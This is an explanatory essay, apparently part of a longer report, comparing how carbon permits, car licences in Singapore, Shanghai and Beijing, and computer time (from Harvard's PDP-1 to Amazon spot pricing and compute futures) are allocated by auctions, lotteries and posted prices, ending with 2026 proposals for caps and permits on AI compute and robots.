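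Failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none, but a study of a larger market had a similar result. *Coase and Cap-and-Trade* (Zaklan, 2023) examined European power companies after most of them lost their free permits in 2013. For the group as a whole, it could not reject the hypothesis that companies' emissions do not depend on whether they receive permits for free.

Hahn and Stavins (2011), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, reviewed permit markets and found that the initial allocation was unimportant in some but not all of them. Reasons it can matter include trading costs, buyers or sellers with market power, and companies that don't try to minimise their costs. It can also matter when the number of free permits a company gets depends on what it does next, which is common.

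Suppose a steelworks emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and a permit for one tonne of emissions costs €80. If its free permits depend only on past output, making another tonne of steel costs €160 in permits. If it instead gets 1.6 free permits for each tonne of steel it makes, the extra tonne costs only €32 in permits. The steelworks still saves €80 for each tonne of emissions it cuts at the same output, so it has as much reason to clean up its process as before. But it has less reason to cut output, and its customers have less reason to switch to other materials.

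The EU's system works roughly like this. Since 2021, it has adjusted a factory's free permits when output changes by more than 15%. The subsidy to output is partly deliberate, since steel production that moves abroad still emits carbon dioxide. The EU is replacing this subsidy with the border levy, which charges importers for the emissions from making their goods. SteelOrbis' *European Commission* (2026) reports that the sectors under the levy received about 54% of free permits from 2021 to 2025. Their free permits will end in 2034.

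The RECLAIM and European power studies cover markets with many participants and easily traded permits, so they are weak evidence about a market in which a few rivals hold most of the permits.

### Carbon prices that lasted and carbon prices that didn't

When the initial allocation of permits doesn't change emissions, a government can give permits away to win support for a cap without weakening it. Hahn and Stavins thought this was a large part of the appeal of permit markets. But the government gives up revenue that could have paid for lower taxes or compensated households.

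Taxes need political support too. Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 at 250 kronor a tonne, as part of a reform that also cut income tax. It soon gave industry a much lower rate. Governments of both left and right kept the tax, and by 2021 the general rate was about 1,200 kronor, or well over $100.

Australia began charging A$23 a tonne for carbon emissions in July 2012. Julia Gillard, the prime minister, had said before the 2010 election that her government would not introduce a carbon tax. The opposition promised to repeal the charge, won the 2013 election and repealed it in July 2014. Compensation through income tax cuts and generous free permits for trade-exposed industries wasn't enough to save the policy. Sweden started with broader political agreement and had taxed fuel for decades, but we can't tell from two countries which difference mattered most.

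The Australian charge was legally a fixed price on an unlimited number of permits, which the government planned to turn into a capped market in 2015. Companies could not save the fixed-price permits they bought, so none held a stock of permits that repeal would make worthless. Permit holders in a capped market have more to lose, which may make such a market harder to abolish, but governments have still cancelled or left capped markets. Ontario cancelled its market in 2018 while companies held unused permits they had paid for, and it compensated only some of those companies. New Jersey left RGGI at the end of 2011 and returned in 2020, and Virginia left at the end of 2023.

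Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. The legislature then created a cap with auctions, and in 2024 about 62% of voters chose to keep it. They may have preferred a cap to a tax, or just wanted to keep a programme that was already paying for things they liked.

Europe's second carbon market faces a similar test before it opens. Many poorer households in Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia still heat with coal, and the four countries warned in November 2026 that the market would cost them tens of billions of euros, according to an Armenian news report, mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները մինչև Սուրբ ծնունդ մոտենում են ածխածնային շուկայի վերափոխմանը* (2026). Germans already pay €65 a tonne under a national scheme, and their government wants the rest of the EU to follow.

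## Car permits in Singapore, Shanghai and Beijing

Singapore, Shanghai and Beijing limit the number of cars by requiring a permit to register one. Singapore and Shanghai auction the permits, while Beijing holds a lottery. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever power station emits it, but the harm a car does depends on how far, where and when its owner drives. An auction favours the people who will pay most, and they may also drive most.

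### Singapore's certificates

Singapore has required a certificate of entitlement (COE) for each new vehicle since 1990. The idea caused much debate at the time, according to the National Library Board's *Certificates of entitlement (COEs)*. A certificate lasts ten years. The owner can then take the vehicle off the register or, under Land Transport Authority rules, renew the certificate at a price based on the average of the last three months' auctions.

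The government has allowed no growth in the number of cars since 2018, so most new certificates replace cars that leave the road. The Land Transport Authority's *Monthly COE Quota for May 2026 to July 2026* (2026) sets out the calculation. For smaller cars, it works like this:

1. Owners took 30,027 of these cars off the register in the year to March 2026. The authority subtracts 2,426 whose certificates it had already set aside to reissue early, which leaves 27,601.
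2. A quarter of that is 6,900. A tenth of these certificates go to an open category, leaving 6,210.
3. The authority adds 105 certificates that earlier winners never used, and 1,119 that it has brought forward from later years or newly created. The total is 7,434 for three months.

Without the early reissues, a year with few new cars would cause a shortage of certificates about ten years later. The Ministry of Transport's *Data On "Cut and Fill" Approach to Reassign COE Quotas* (2025) counts 30,813 certificates redistributed or added since May 2023.

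Singapore's Land Transport Authority auctions certificates of entitlement (COEs) twice a month, with separate quotas for smaller cars, larger cars, goods vehicles and buses, and motorcycles. Buyers can use open-category certificates for anything except a motorcycle, but mostly use them for large cars. Each bidder enters the most they are willing to pay and can raise it before bidding closes, as AsiaOne's *COE prices 2026* (2026) explains. All the winners in a category pay the same price. The Land Transport Authority's *COE Bidding Results 2026* (2026) lists 5,614 bids for 3,150 certificates in the first auction of April, which raised about S$297 million.

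In Singapore, a certificate for a smaller car cost S$102,009 in early January 2026. By 4 November the price had reached a record S$139,001, according to CNA's *Category A COE premium hits record S$139,001 in latest bidding exercise* (2026). Two weeks later it had fallen to S$130,100, and a certificate for a larger car cost S$125,600. The Business Times' *Mainstream cars see biggest drop for 2026 as record premium kills sales* (2026) attributes the year's rise to popular Chinese brands and to buyers rushing to get electric-car incentives before they are cut in 2027.

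### Set charges beside the auction

Buyers also pay a registration tax based on the car's import value. Because the number of certificates is capped, a change in this tax mainly changes what people bid for them. Electric cars get a discount of up to S$30,000 on the tax in 2026, so their buyers can bid more. When the authority announced the discount in *Extension of VES and EEAI to Support Vehicle Electrification*, it warned that certificate prices would probably rise for a while.

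In February 2026 the government made the opposite kind of change. Owners who give up a car early get back part of the registration tax, and the government halved the maximum refund to S$30,000. At the next auction, the price for larger cars fell by S$5,889, while the price for smaller cars hardly moved (*Mainstream car premium exceeds that of large cars for the first time*, The Business Times, 2026). Observers blamed the smaller refund, which is plausible, but one fall is weak evidence because the price for larger cars had moved by almost three times as much between two auctions the previous autumn.

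Neither the certificate nor the registration tax depends on how much the owner drives, so Singapore also charges drivers for using busy roads. These charges reduce the harm each car causes, which allows the city to issue more certificates. It added 10,500 between 1997 and 2003 after introducing electronic road pricing. The New Paper's *LTA to add up to 20,000 COEs across vehicle categories* (2024) reports that Singapore would add up to 20,000 more from 2025, about 2% of all vehicles, because people were driving less and a new satellite system would help it manage congestion. The system could also charge by distance, but the government had not decided whether to do so.

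Singapore created a separate permit quota for smaller cars so that ordinary buyers wouldn't have to compete with luxury buyers. But manufacturers now adjust expensive models to fit under the quota's power limit, and on 7 October 2026 permit prices in the two car categories were S$99 apart. The Straits Times' *Merging Cat A and B, rebates based on car value* reports that the authority proposed a single quota, with a S$15,000 rebate for the cheapest cars and a S$15,000 surcharge for the most expensive.

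Suppose one family would pay up to S$95,000 to register a cheap car, and another would pay up to S$115,000 to register a luxury car. With the adjustments, the first can bid S$110,000 and the second only S$100,000, so the first wins. But Walter Theseira, an academic quoted in CNA's *Proposed COE changes could better separate luxury, mass-market models*, points out that the scheme guarantees a gap between the two prices but doesn't guarantee that either will fall, because buyers may add the rebate to their bids. The government was still considering the plan in early November.

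Singapore's government has rejected a separate quota for private-hire cars because it doesn't know how many certificates they need. Setting aside too many would raise prices for private buyers, while setting aside too few would raise fares. AsiaOne's *Govt decides to not have separate COE category for private-hire cars* quotes a minister concluding that the split should be left to the market.

### Shanghai's auction and its price limits

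Shanghai auctioned its first car licence in 1986. *Better Lucky Than Rich?* (Li, 2014), a draft study of the Shanghai and Beijing systems, reports that Shanghai once used reserve prices to protect local industry. In 1998 the reserve price was 20,000 yuan for a car made in Shanghai and 100,000 yuan for one made elsewhere. Hubei, a province with its own car industry, retaliated with a 70,000-yuan charge on Shanghai brands. The dispute ended in 2000, when Shanghai dropped the reserve price for all Chinese-made cars.

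Under rules introduced in 2008, Shanghai held a 90-minute online auction each month, and winners paid what they had bid. Each person could make one bid in the first hour and revise it twice in the last half hour. A revised bid had to be within 300 yuan of the lowest winning bid at that moment. If that bid was 60,000 yuan, someone willing to pay 200,000 could revise their bid to 60,300 at most. Bidding high in the first hour would have been safer, but a winner would have had to pay the full bid.

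The city wanted to prevent sudden price changes, but the rule also hid how much people valued a licence. Li describes an experiment by Liao and Holt in which participants started with very low bids and ended well below what a licence was worth to them, especially if they valued it highly. Such an auction may not give licences to the people who value them most. The city's auction raised about 6.7 billion yuan ($1 billion) in 2012. The average bid rose from 23,370 yuan in January 2008 to 69,346 yuan at the end of 2012.

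### Beijing's lottery

Beijing announced its limit on 23 December 2010 and held the first draw a month later. There were 187,420 entrants for 17,600 private licences, so about 9% won. The chance of winning had fallen to 1% by the end of 2013 and to 0.6% by June 2024. Residents could enter, as could outsiders who had paid income tax in the city for five years. Winners had six months to register a car and could not transfer the licence. Anyone who scrapped a car could keep its licence for the next one.

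Long odds encourage people to enter before they want a car, which makes the odds worse for people who need one now. At odds of one in 100, someone who enters every month for four years has a 38% chance of winning. Liu, Li and Shen estimate that households enter at least four years earlier, on average, than they would if there were no limit. They attribute more than half of the lottery's total welfare loss to these timing effects.

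Some people evaded the ban on transfers. VoxChina describes online advertisements for selling and renting plates, and Li mentions reports of a black-market price of about 200,000 yuan in 2012. The buyer took a serious risk, because the lottery winner remained the car's legal owner.

### How Li valued a licence

Beijing's licences had no official price, and Shanghai's bids were a poor measure of what a licence was worth to bidders. Li therefore estimated what people would pay for a licence from monthly sales of each car model in Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing and Tianjin between 2008 and 2012. The estimate also used car prices, household incomes and a Ford survey of new-car buyers.

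1. Nanjing and Tianjin had no limit, and their sales had followed a similar trend to Beijing's before 2011. Using them for comparison, Li estimated that people in Beijing would have bought about 1.14 million new cars in 2012 without the limit. They actually bought about 520,000.
2. In Shanghai, a first-time buyer paid for a car and a licence, but someone replacing an old car paid only for the car. This difference helped Li estimate how strongly buyers respond to price.
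3. The Ford survey gave the incomes of new-car buyers, which Li used to estimate how willingness to pay varies with income.
4. Li then simulated households and calculated how much each would gain from being able to buy the car it liked best. That gain is the most the household would pay for a licence.

In this model, an auction of Beijing's 259,800 licences in 2012 would have cleared at 82,210 yuan. For Shanghai, the model gives a clearing price of 53,020 yuan, close to an actual lowest winning bid of 52,800. The close match is not surprising, because Li had already fitted the model so that the number of buyers at Shanghai's actual prices matched the number of licences on offer. Li nevertheless takes the match as a sign that the model works.

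### When the highest bidders do the most harm

Li used a travel survey of Beijing households to estimate external cost. The poorest group drove 15,300 km a year and the richest 25,100 km. Richer households also tended to buy cars that burn more fuel. Li put the external cost of driving at 0.85 yuan per kilometre, mostly for congestion and air pollution, and added it up over 15 years. The table shows the results in billions of yuan.

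| Beijing's 2012 licences | Lottery | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the people who get them | 5.4 | 48.4 |
| External cost | 33.0 | 40.2 |
| Value minus external cost | −27.6 | 8.1 |

The auction's winners would do about 7 billion yuan more harm than the lottery's, but they value their licences at 43 billion yuan more, so the auction's net benefit is about 36 billion yuan higher. In the published version of the study, also called *Better Lucky Than Rich?*, Li (2018) reduced this figure to 30 billion yuan, or nearly $5 billion.

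The draft may undervalue the lottery. In its estimates, Beijing households willing to pay for a licence would pay 53,200 yuan on average. A random draw among those households would be worth about 13.8 billion yuan, not 5.4 billion. The auction would still be worth about 27 billion yuan more. Black-market sales would narrow the gap further, because they move licences to people who value them more.

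Moving a licence from one person to another is worthwhile if the gain in value exceeds the extra harm the second person causes. An auction therefore gives licences to the wrong people if each extra yuan of willingness to pay comes with more than one yuan of extra harm. In Li's figures it comes with only about 0.2 yuan, so harm would have to rise about five times as fast before a lottery did better than the auction.

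Li did not observe how far actual bidders drive, and instead linked willingness to pay to harm through income. Richer households pay more for licences in the model and drive more in the survey. Among people with the same income, those who drive more may well bid more. If so, the true link is stronger than Li estimated, though it would have to be much stronger to reverse the result.

Charging people for the harm their driving does would weaken the link between high bids and harmful driving. Suppose a licence is worth 100,000 yuan to one person, whose driving will do 90,000 yuan of harm, and 50,000 yuan to another, whose driving will do 20,000. With an auction alone, the first person wins, although the city would be better off if the second did. If both know they will have to pay for the harm as they drive, the first bids 10,000 yuan and the second 30,000, so the second wins.

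Beijing's cap was also too loose in Li's model. The best number of licences was about 126,000, less than half of what Beijing issued, and an auction of that many would have cleared at 157,500 yuan. When Li counted only ten years of harm, the best number rose to about 184,000. Beijing cut its annual quota to 150,000 in 2014.

### Who is priced out

The main argument for a lottery is that a poor family has the same chance of winning as a rich one. The income data in Li's draft suggest that Shanghai's auction kept many poorer households from buying cars. The table covers households with incomes below 96,000 yuan (about $16,000) in 2012.

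| City | How it allocated licences | Share of all households | Share of new-car buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Auction | 47% | 7% |
| Beijing | Lottery | 67% | 32% |
| Nanjing | No limit | 56% | 16% |
| Tianjin | No limit | 71% | 28% |

These households bought relatively few cars even where there was no limit, so the auction was not the only reason for the gap in Shanghai. The figures also include people replacing a car, who did not need a new licence. But Shanghai's gap was by far the widest relative to these households' share of the population.

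Li's calculation counts a yuan as equally valuable to everyone. A rich household may offer 150,000 yuan for a licence for a car it would find convenient, while a poor one can offer only 50,000 for a car it needs to take a disabled child to hospital. Giving the licence to the poor household instead of the rich one then counts as a loss of 100,000 yuan. In *A New Evaluation Criterion for Allocation Mechanisms*, Rong, Sun and Wang (2019) propose measuring equality separately, by how much a buyer's chance of getting a licence depends on their budget. However, a lottery doesn't give priority to need either, and at odds of one in 100 the poor household will probably lose.

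An auction also raises money that can help people who will never own a car. Li estimates that Beijing could have raised nearly 20 billion yuan in 2012, or about 2,800 yuan per household. That was more than the city spent on public transport subsidies. Shanghai has spent its auction revenue on roads and public transport. Whether an auction helps poorer people overall depends on how the city spends the money.

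Few people in Beijing seem to have wanted a pure auction. In a 2013 survey of 800 residents, nearly 70% said the lottery needed to change. Of those, 42% wanted to abolish it, 42% wanted a mixture of lottery and auction, and only 8% wanted an auction alone. Tianjin and Hangzhou adopted such mixtures in early 2014.

In Singapore, participants in official discussions in 2026 suggested giving priority to large families with young children and charging more to owners of several cars, according to The Straits Times' *Commuters call for review of car ownership policies*. In January 2025, Hazel Poa, an opposition member of parliament, had proposed that the government give every adult citizen and permanent resident bidding credits each month, with more for parents of young children, older people and people with disabilities. Recipients would be able to sell the credits they didn't need.

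The government replied that people willing and able to pay would still end up with the certificates, and that credits might trade at hidden and inflated prices (CNA, *PSP’s COE credit system proposal well-intentioned but unlikely to be effective*). Poa herself acknowledged the first point, which is probably right. Her scheme would mainly change who receives the scarcity rent, with drivers paying much of it to people without cars instead of to the treasury.

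## Selling computer time, from a 1960s university to cloud markets

Computer time is scarce because machines are expensive, whereas car permits are scarce because a city limits them. When someone uses an hour of computer time, the main effect on other people is that they can't use that hour. A seller of compute itself, as distinct from permits to use it, can therefore largely ignore external cost. The seller still has to find out who values each hour most, and universities and companies have tried both auctions and set prices.

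### Auctions with artificial money

In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on Harvard's PDP-1, an early computer. Users bid for slots on a posted schedule in an artificial currency called yen, and more important projects received more of it. After a slot had passed, users got back the yen they had spent on it. Nobody could run out of yen before the end of the month, so the auction avoided the swings in use that monthly budgets tend to cause.

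Suppose a professor has 40 yen and a student has 10. The professor can outbid the student for any one hour, but not for every hour. If the professor spreads the 40 yen over five hours, at 8 yen each, the student can win one of them by bidding 9.

AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008), in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, call this the earliest computing market they know of. Few later ones came into regular use. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, explain that early shared computers mostly had cooperative users and a single owner, so pricing schemes were more trouble than they were worth. Users also find it hard to say what four hours of machine time is worth a week before a deadline, or even how much time a job will need. With artificial currencies, heavy users run out, others hoard,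 and each new user's starting balance adds to inflation.

AuYoung and colleagues tried to solve the currency problems in two auctions for shared research equipment. Each user held shares, and the system paid the auction's revenue back to all users in proportion to their shares. If Alice has 80 of 100 shares and Bob has 20, a winning bid of 100 costs Alice 20 after the payout, but costs Bob 80. Alice therefore has priority, but still loses something by bidding for time she doesn't need. The system also taxed savings above a set balance to discourage hoarding. One of the auctions began with open bids and later switched to sealed ones. AuYoung and colleagues report that showing users more about the market made it easier to use, but also let them behave in ways that hurt everyone else.

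### Google's internal market

Google tried an auction on a much larger scale. It had been giving its engineering teams quotas of computing resources at a fixed internal price, which left some clusters crowded and others half empty. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2009) describes six experimental auctions that Google held over several months. Teams received budgets in internal dollars and could buy resources from the company or trade them with each other.

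A processor is of little use without memory and disk space in the same place, so teams bid for bundles. The auction worked like this:

1. A team lists the bundles it would accept and the most it will pay. For example, it might want 200 processors with matching memory and disk in either cluster 1 or cluster 2. A team can also offer resources for sale at a minimum price.
2. A program starts the price of each resource in each cluster at a reserve price.
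3. For each team, the program picks the cheapest acceptable bundle at those prices, or nothing if even that one costs more than the team's limit.
4. Where demand exceeds supply, the program raises the price a little and repeats step 3. It stops when demand no longer exceeds supply anywhere.

This is the ascending clock auction, except that each team bids once and software runs the rounds. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the auction took a few minutes.

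The reserve prices depended on how busy each cluster was. One formula multiplied a resource's cost by e raised to the power 2(x − 0.5), where x is the cluster's utilisation on a scale from 0 to 1. A machine that costs $100 would have a reserve price of $223 in a cluster at 0.9 and $55 in one at 0.2. At those prices, a team would save money by moving its software to the emptier cluster if the engineering work cost $100, but not if it cost $200. Google's managers didn't have to know how much moving would cost each team.

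Teams responded much as Google had hoped. Most bids were for resources in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from overused ones. Several large teams sold space in the most expensive clusters and moved out, while others paid a large premium to keep growing there.

Stokely and colleagues don't estimate how much value the moves created, and the auction was not designed to maximise it. The algorithm searches for prices at which nothing is oversubscribed, and there may be many such sets of prices. Some of the improvement also came from the reserve prices. Stokely and colleagues note that when few teams bid, the system becomes a list of fixed prices that differ between clusters. Google might have achieved much of the improvement by posting those prices without an auction.

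Google displayed provisional prices while bidding was open, and teams apparently came to bid just enough to win rather than what the machines were worth to them. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between the most a winning team offered and the price it paid fell from 0.9% to 0.1%. Some teams also began buying in one auction to sell at a profit in the next, and Google redesigned its budgeting to discourage hoarding.

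### Amazon asks its customers to bid

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out virtual machines by the hour. In 2009 customers could pay a fixed *on-demand* price, or pay a yearly fee to reserve a machine at a lower hourly rate. Amazon had to keep spare machines ready for both groups, and those machines earned no revenue while idle.

On 14 December 2009, Amazon began selling its spare computing capacity as *spot instances*. Customers named the highest hourly price they would pay, and their machine ran while that bid was at or above the spot price. Everyone paid the spot price, not their own bid. If the spot price rose above the bid, Amazon shut the machine down and did not charge for the unfinished hour. ITPro's *Amazon opens EC2 up to auction-style payments* quotes an Amazon manager saying customers had been asking for extra capacity, even for a few hours at a time.

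Amazon said the price depended on supply and demand, which suggested a uniform-price auction with the highest losing bid as the price. Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013), in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, tested this against 64 price histories, covering eight types of machine in four regions with two operating systems. They found several patterns that real bids would be unlikely to produce:

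- Prices nearly always stayed within a narrow band. Within it, the share of time a bid would have been high enough rose in a straight line with the bid. The lines had the same shape for different machines in different parts of the world.
- A bid just above the band would usually have kept a machine running more than 95% of the time. Customers had little reason to bid inside the band, yet that is where most prices were.
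- Use of three IBM clouds followed a strong weekly cycle. The Amazon prices that Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues checked had no such cycle.

They concluded that Amazon usually set the price itself through a hidden reserve price that moved at random. In their reconstruction, each price change equals −0.7 times the previous change plus random noise, and the program redraws the noise if the price would leave the band. After a rise of 1 cent, for example, the price next falls by about 0.7 cents on average. Their simulated auctions produced the same straight-line pattern as Amazon's prices when the reserve price followed this rule, but not when it was constant.

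Prices were above the band only 2% of the time on average, so Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues attribute the other 98% to the hidden rule. That figure relies on data up to July 2010 and on an inference about an algorithm Amazon never disclosed. But the inference is strong because the patterns appeared and vanished abruptly. Prices in the first few weeks looked like those of a real auction with a constant reserve, then the band appeared in January 2010 and was gone by October 2011.

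A reserve price makes sense for a seller with more spare machines than bidders. Without one, the highest losing bid might be close to zero, and customers would abandon on-demand machines for almost free ones. Changing the reserve price at random also stops customers from safely bidding the exact minimum. Agmon Ben-Yehuda told DCD, in *Amazon's spotty pricing*, that she objected only to Amazon's statement that its prices came from supply and demand, because researchers and customers had relied on that statement. Several studies had treated the prices as evidence of what customers would pay.

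The early rules also had a loophole. After a price change, the price never changed again within the first hour or between 90 and 120 minutes, so customers could predict when the next change was likely. Someone who bid the current price at the right moment had about a one-in-four chance of being shut down before the hour ended, which would give them an average of 45 minutes free. Amazon later made the timing harder to predict.

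### The end of bidding

Because winners paid the spot price, a very high bid seemed like a cheap way to avoid being shut down. Suppose the spot price is usually $0.30 and the on-demand price is $1. A customer who bids $20 still pays $0.30 most of the time and expects any spike to drive other customers away within minutes. But if two customers do this and only one machine is left, the price jumps to $20. The head of AutoScalr, which resells Amazon's services, told DCD that some prices went extraordinarily high, to something like 1,000 times. Amazon then capped them at ten times the on-demand price.

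On 28 November 2017 Amazon stopped using bids to set Spot prices. AWS said in *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017) that prices would adjust gradually to long-term trends in supply and demand. Customers could still set a maximum price but no longer had to, and a higher maximum no longer displaced other customers. Amazon still reclaimed machines with two minutes' notice when it needed them. Writing for Amazon, Chelupati and Pary reported in *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model* that interruptions had fallen significantly and now averaged less than 5% over a month.

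*Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing*, by George, Wolski and colleagues, compared prices before and after the 2017 change and, according to DCD, found average increases of between 37% and 61%. Changes in demand may explain some of the increase. Wolski's team was more concerned about the loss of predictability. It had built a tool that calculated how much American universities should bid for a day of computing with a 99% chance of no interruption. The tool relied on prices rising before machines ran out, which stopped happening after 2017.

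As with any set price on a capped quantity, Amazon then has to use something other than the price to decide who gets a machine. The head of AutoScalr said it was a big mystery how Amazon chose whom to interrupt. Wolski described the new system as retail pricing that changes over time, with Amazon in full control.

Auctions for cloud computing have not disappeared entirely. Rackspace's *History of Spot Instances* advertises one that the company opened in 2024.

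### Why a posted price can suit both sides

Customers may prefer a posted price even when it is higher than the average auction price. Suppose a job needs ten uninterrupted hours. At auction, a machine costs an average of $0.30 an hour, but there is a 50% chance that a higher bidder will take it after five hours. If that happens, the job has to start again and then runs without interruption. The customer pays for 12.5 hours on average, or $3.75. A guaranteed machine at a posted price of $0.35 an hour would cost $3.50, and the job would finish in ten hours. Customers who can save their progress lose less work when interrupted, so they have more reason to accept interruptions.

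Universities with fixed grants also need to know what a project will cost. *Notes on Cloud computing principles* (2015) describes how a provider can take on the risk of price changes by selling reservations at the expected future price plus a premium. Bidding also takes effort, which may not improve the result. Sharma, Irwin and Shenoy argue in *How Not to Bid the Cloud* that sophisticated strategies did no better than simple ones in Amazon's market, because a wide range of bids gave the same cost and availability.

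A posted price can also earn the seller more. *Fixed and Market Pricing for Cloud Services* (2012) models a provider that offers on-demand machines at a fixed price and considers adding a spot market. The provider usually earns more from the fixed price alone. A spot market sells machines that would have been idle, but it also gives some customers who would have paid full price a reason to wait for a lower one.

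Amazon's choice therefore doesn't show that posted prices allocate compute better. Amazon wants profit and can add machines when demand grows, whereas a government with a fixed cap can't. Amazon also had thousands of customers who could go elsewhere, so it could lose business if interruptions annoyed them.

### Computer time for public research

Governments that provide compute for research usually want to help people who couldn't afford the market price, so they avoid auctions. In the United States, researchers apply to the National AI Research Resource pilot, which the National Science Foundation opened in January 2024. Reviewers assess the proposals, and successful applicants receive free time on public supercomputers or credits for commercial clouds. The federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* called for more private computing resources for the pilot and for a permanent programme to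 follow it.

This resembles the hearings the FCC once held for radio licences, though a bad decision matters less because a grant of computer time soon runs out. Reviewers can consider scientific value, which a rich applicant's bid would not measure. But applicants who pay nothing for extra time will tend to ask for too much. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* describes the same problem inside shared computers, where users always choose the highest priority if they can set their own, and administrators make mistakes when they set it for them.

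India instead charges a set price, based on suppliers' bids and subsidised by the government. Its IndiaAI Mission invited cloud companies to bid to supply AI chips, then asked the other bidders to match the lowest price offered for each type. The government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users, such as startups, students and researchers. In 2025 the average price after the subsidy was about ₹65 ($0.75) per chip-hour. Even this price gives users a reason not to request chips they won't use. But if it is below the clearing price, officials must still choose among the applicants.

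### Exchanges and futures

The *AI Action Plan* proposed improving the financial market for compute. According to the plan, companies often have to sign long contracts for large-scale computing power, and most academics and many startups can't afford these contracts.

Paul Milgrom, one of the designers of the FCC's auctions, is working on an auction market for GPU time. In July 2025 his company Auctionomics announced a partnership with OneChronos, which runs a stock-trading system. Their auction would accept package bids, which the FCC had once thought too complicated. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, gives the example of a buyer who wants Nvidia's B200 chips but would take older H100s for more hours at a slightly lower total price. Another buyer might let someone with an urgent job interrupt its work in return for a discount. Buyers could also resell time they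 didn't need. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* reported that the partners would not name any participants, and that a rival, Compute Exchange, said it had already held an auction that year. By September 2025 Milgrom's group was hinting that it would launch soon.

Other companies want to sell *futures*, contracts that lock in a price for a later date. According to the news site Transformer, three American ventures were preparing compute futures in the summer of 2026, subject to regulators' approval. CME Group, a large futures exchange, was working with Silicon Data and planned to start selling them that year. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange was working with Ornn, and a startup called Architect hoped to launch before either of them.

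Buyers and sellers of these futures would settle the difference between the agreed price and the market price in money, so the futures would not allocate any chips. Suppose a data centre expects to rent out a million chip-hours next year and sells futures on them at $3 an hour. If the market price falls to $2, the data centre earns $1 million less from its customers but gains $1 million on the futures. Lenders might charge it less because its income would be more certain. An AI company worried about rising prices could buy the futures.

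### Why an hour of compute is hard to standardise

The hedge works only if the contract tracks the price the data centre gets. If the data centre's price falls to $2 while the index behind the futures falls only to $2.80, the data centre loses $1 million in rent and gains just $200,000 on the futures. Traders call the risk of such a mismatch *basis risk*, and it is large for compute because an hour on one chip can be worth much more than an hour on another.

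Part of the difference is in the machines themselves. Transformer reports that Silicon Data found differences of up to 38% in the performance of rented Nvidia chips. Memory, cooling, software and the network between chips all matter. A thousand chips with fast connections in one building can train a large model together, but the same number scattered across ten cities may exchange data too slowly to do so, even though their theoretical capacity in FLOP is the same.

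The value of compute also depends on where and when it is available. Data may be expensive or illegal to move, so a cheap chip in another country may be no substitute for a local one. Unused compute can't be stored for later, and a training run may need the same thousand chips for weeks without a break. Amazon treats each type and size of machine in each zone as a separate pool. Google's internal market could use simpler categories because one company owned all the machines and knew what was in them.

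Forward Market Design's *The Race to Build Compute Markets* describes the resulting trade-off. A broad contract will attract more traders than one that specifies the chip, network, place and hours, but it will fit each trader's needs badly. Hardware owners also want long contracts they can borrow against, while many users want capacity for a few days.

Architect's index adjusts private rental prices for location and configuration. A cloud company could distort the index by reporting a high price for chips while secretly discounting storage in the same deal. The index also leaves out the largest AI companies, which build their own data centres or negotiate secret contracts. Ofcom could base its spectrum fees on published auction results, but a regulator estimating the market price of a very large training cluster would find few public sales to use.

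## Proposals for compute permits and caps

Cloud providers and exchanges sell compute to whoever will pay, and suppliers build more when demand grows. Four proposals from 2026 would instead limit how much compute companies can build or how they can use it. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July, recommends Plan A, an international deal in which governments would auction tradable permits to build computing hardware and robots. Christoph proposes selling permits for high-stakes training runs. *AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, would give companies free allowances for inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean, would limit the share of its compute that each company can use to make AI more capable.

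| Proposal | What it limits | Who gets the first permits | Price | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | New computing hardware and robots | The highest bidders | Auction price | Yes |
| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training runs, weighted by risk | Buyers at auction | Auction price | Yes |
| *AI Cap-and-Trade* | Electricity for inference | Large companies, by a benchmark | Free | Yes |
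| Larsen and Dean | Each company's share of compute for capabilities research | Every company, as a percentage of its own compute | Free | No |

### Plan A's permits for chips and robots

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and other countries join later. They confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and let production of compute and robots grow at most fourfold a year.

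In the scenario, the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents of compute, about 2,900 times the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Fourfold growth a year is roughly today's pace. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites an Epoch AI estimate that frontier models' computing power doubles every six months. The cap restricts companies only because AI and robots would otherwise build much faster than people do now.

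By then a robot permit costs about $200,000. Selling 80 million of them would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each American. The government pays the proceeds to the public as a "citizen's dividend", which is $45,000 per person in 2032 in the scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, the dividend instead starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for rapidly falling prices. Both projections depend on American output growing by more than 80% a year.

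The permit price looks low for such a world, because a robot that earns $100,000 a year after running costs would earn back the price of its permit in two years. But if the cap keeps quadrupling every year, there could be 16 robots in 2034 for every one in 2032, and each would probably earn much less. Buyers who expect this won't pay as if a robot will earn its 2032 income for ten years. They will pay more if they expect governments to tighten the cap, so the price depends heavily on what they believe about future policy.

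Countries have no obvious rule for dividing the cap between them. Equal permits per person would give China about four times as many as the United States. Shares based on what each country already has would favour China if the permits covered robots and the United States if they covered chips. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. A government that earns $200,000 per permit has a strong reason to ask for a higher cap, because another 8 million permits would bring in $1.6 trillion at that price.

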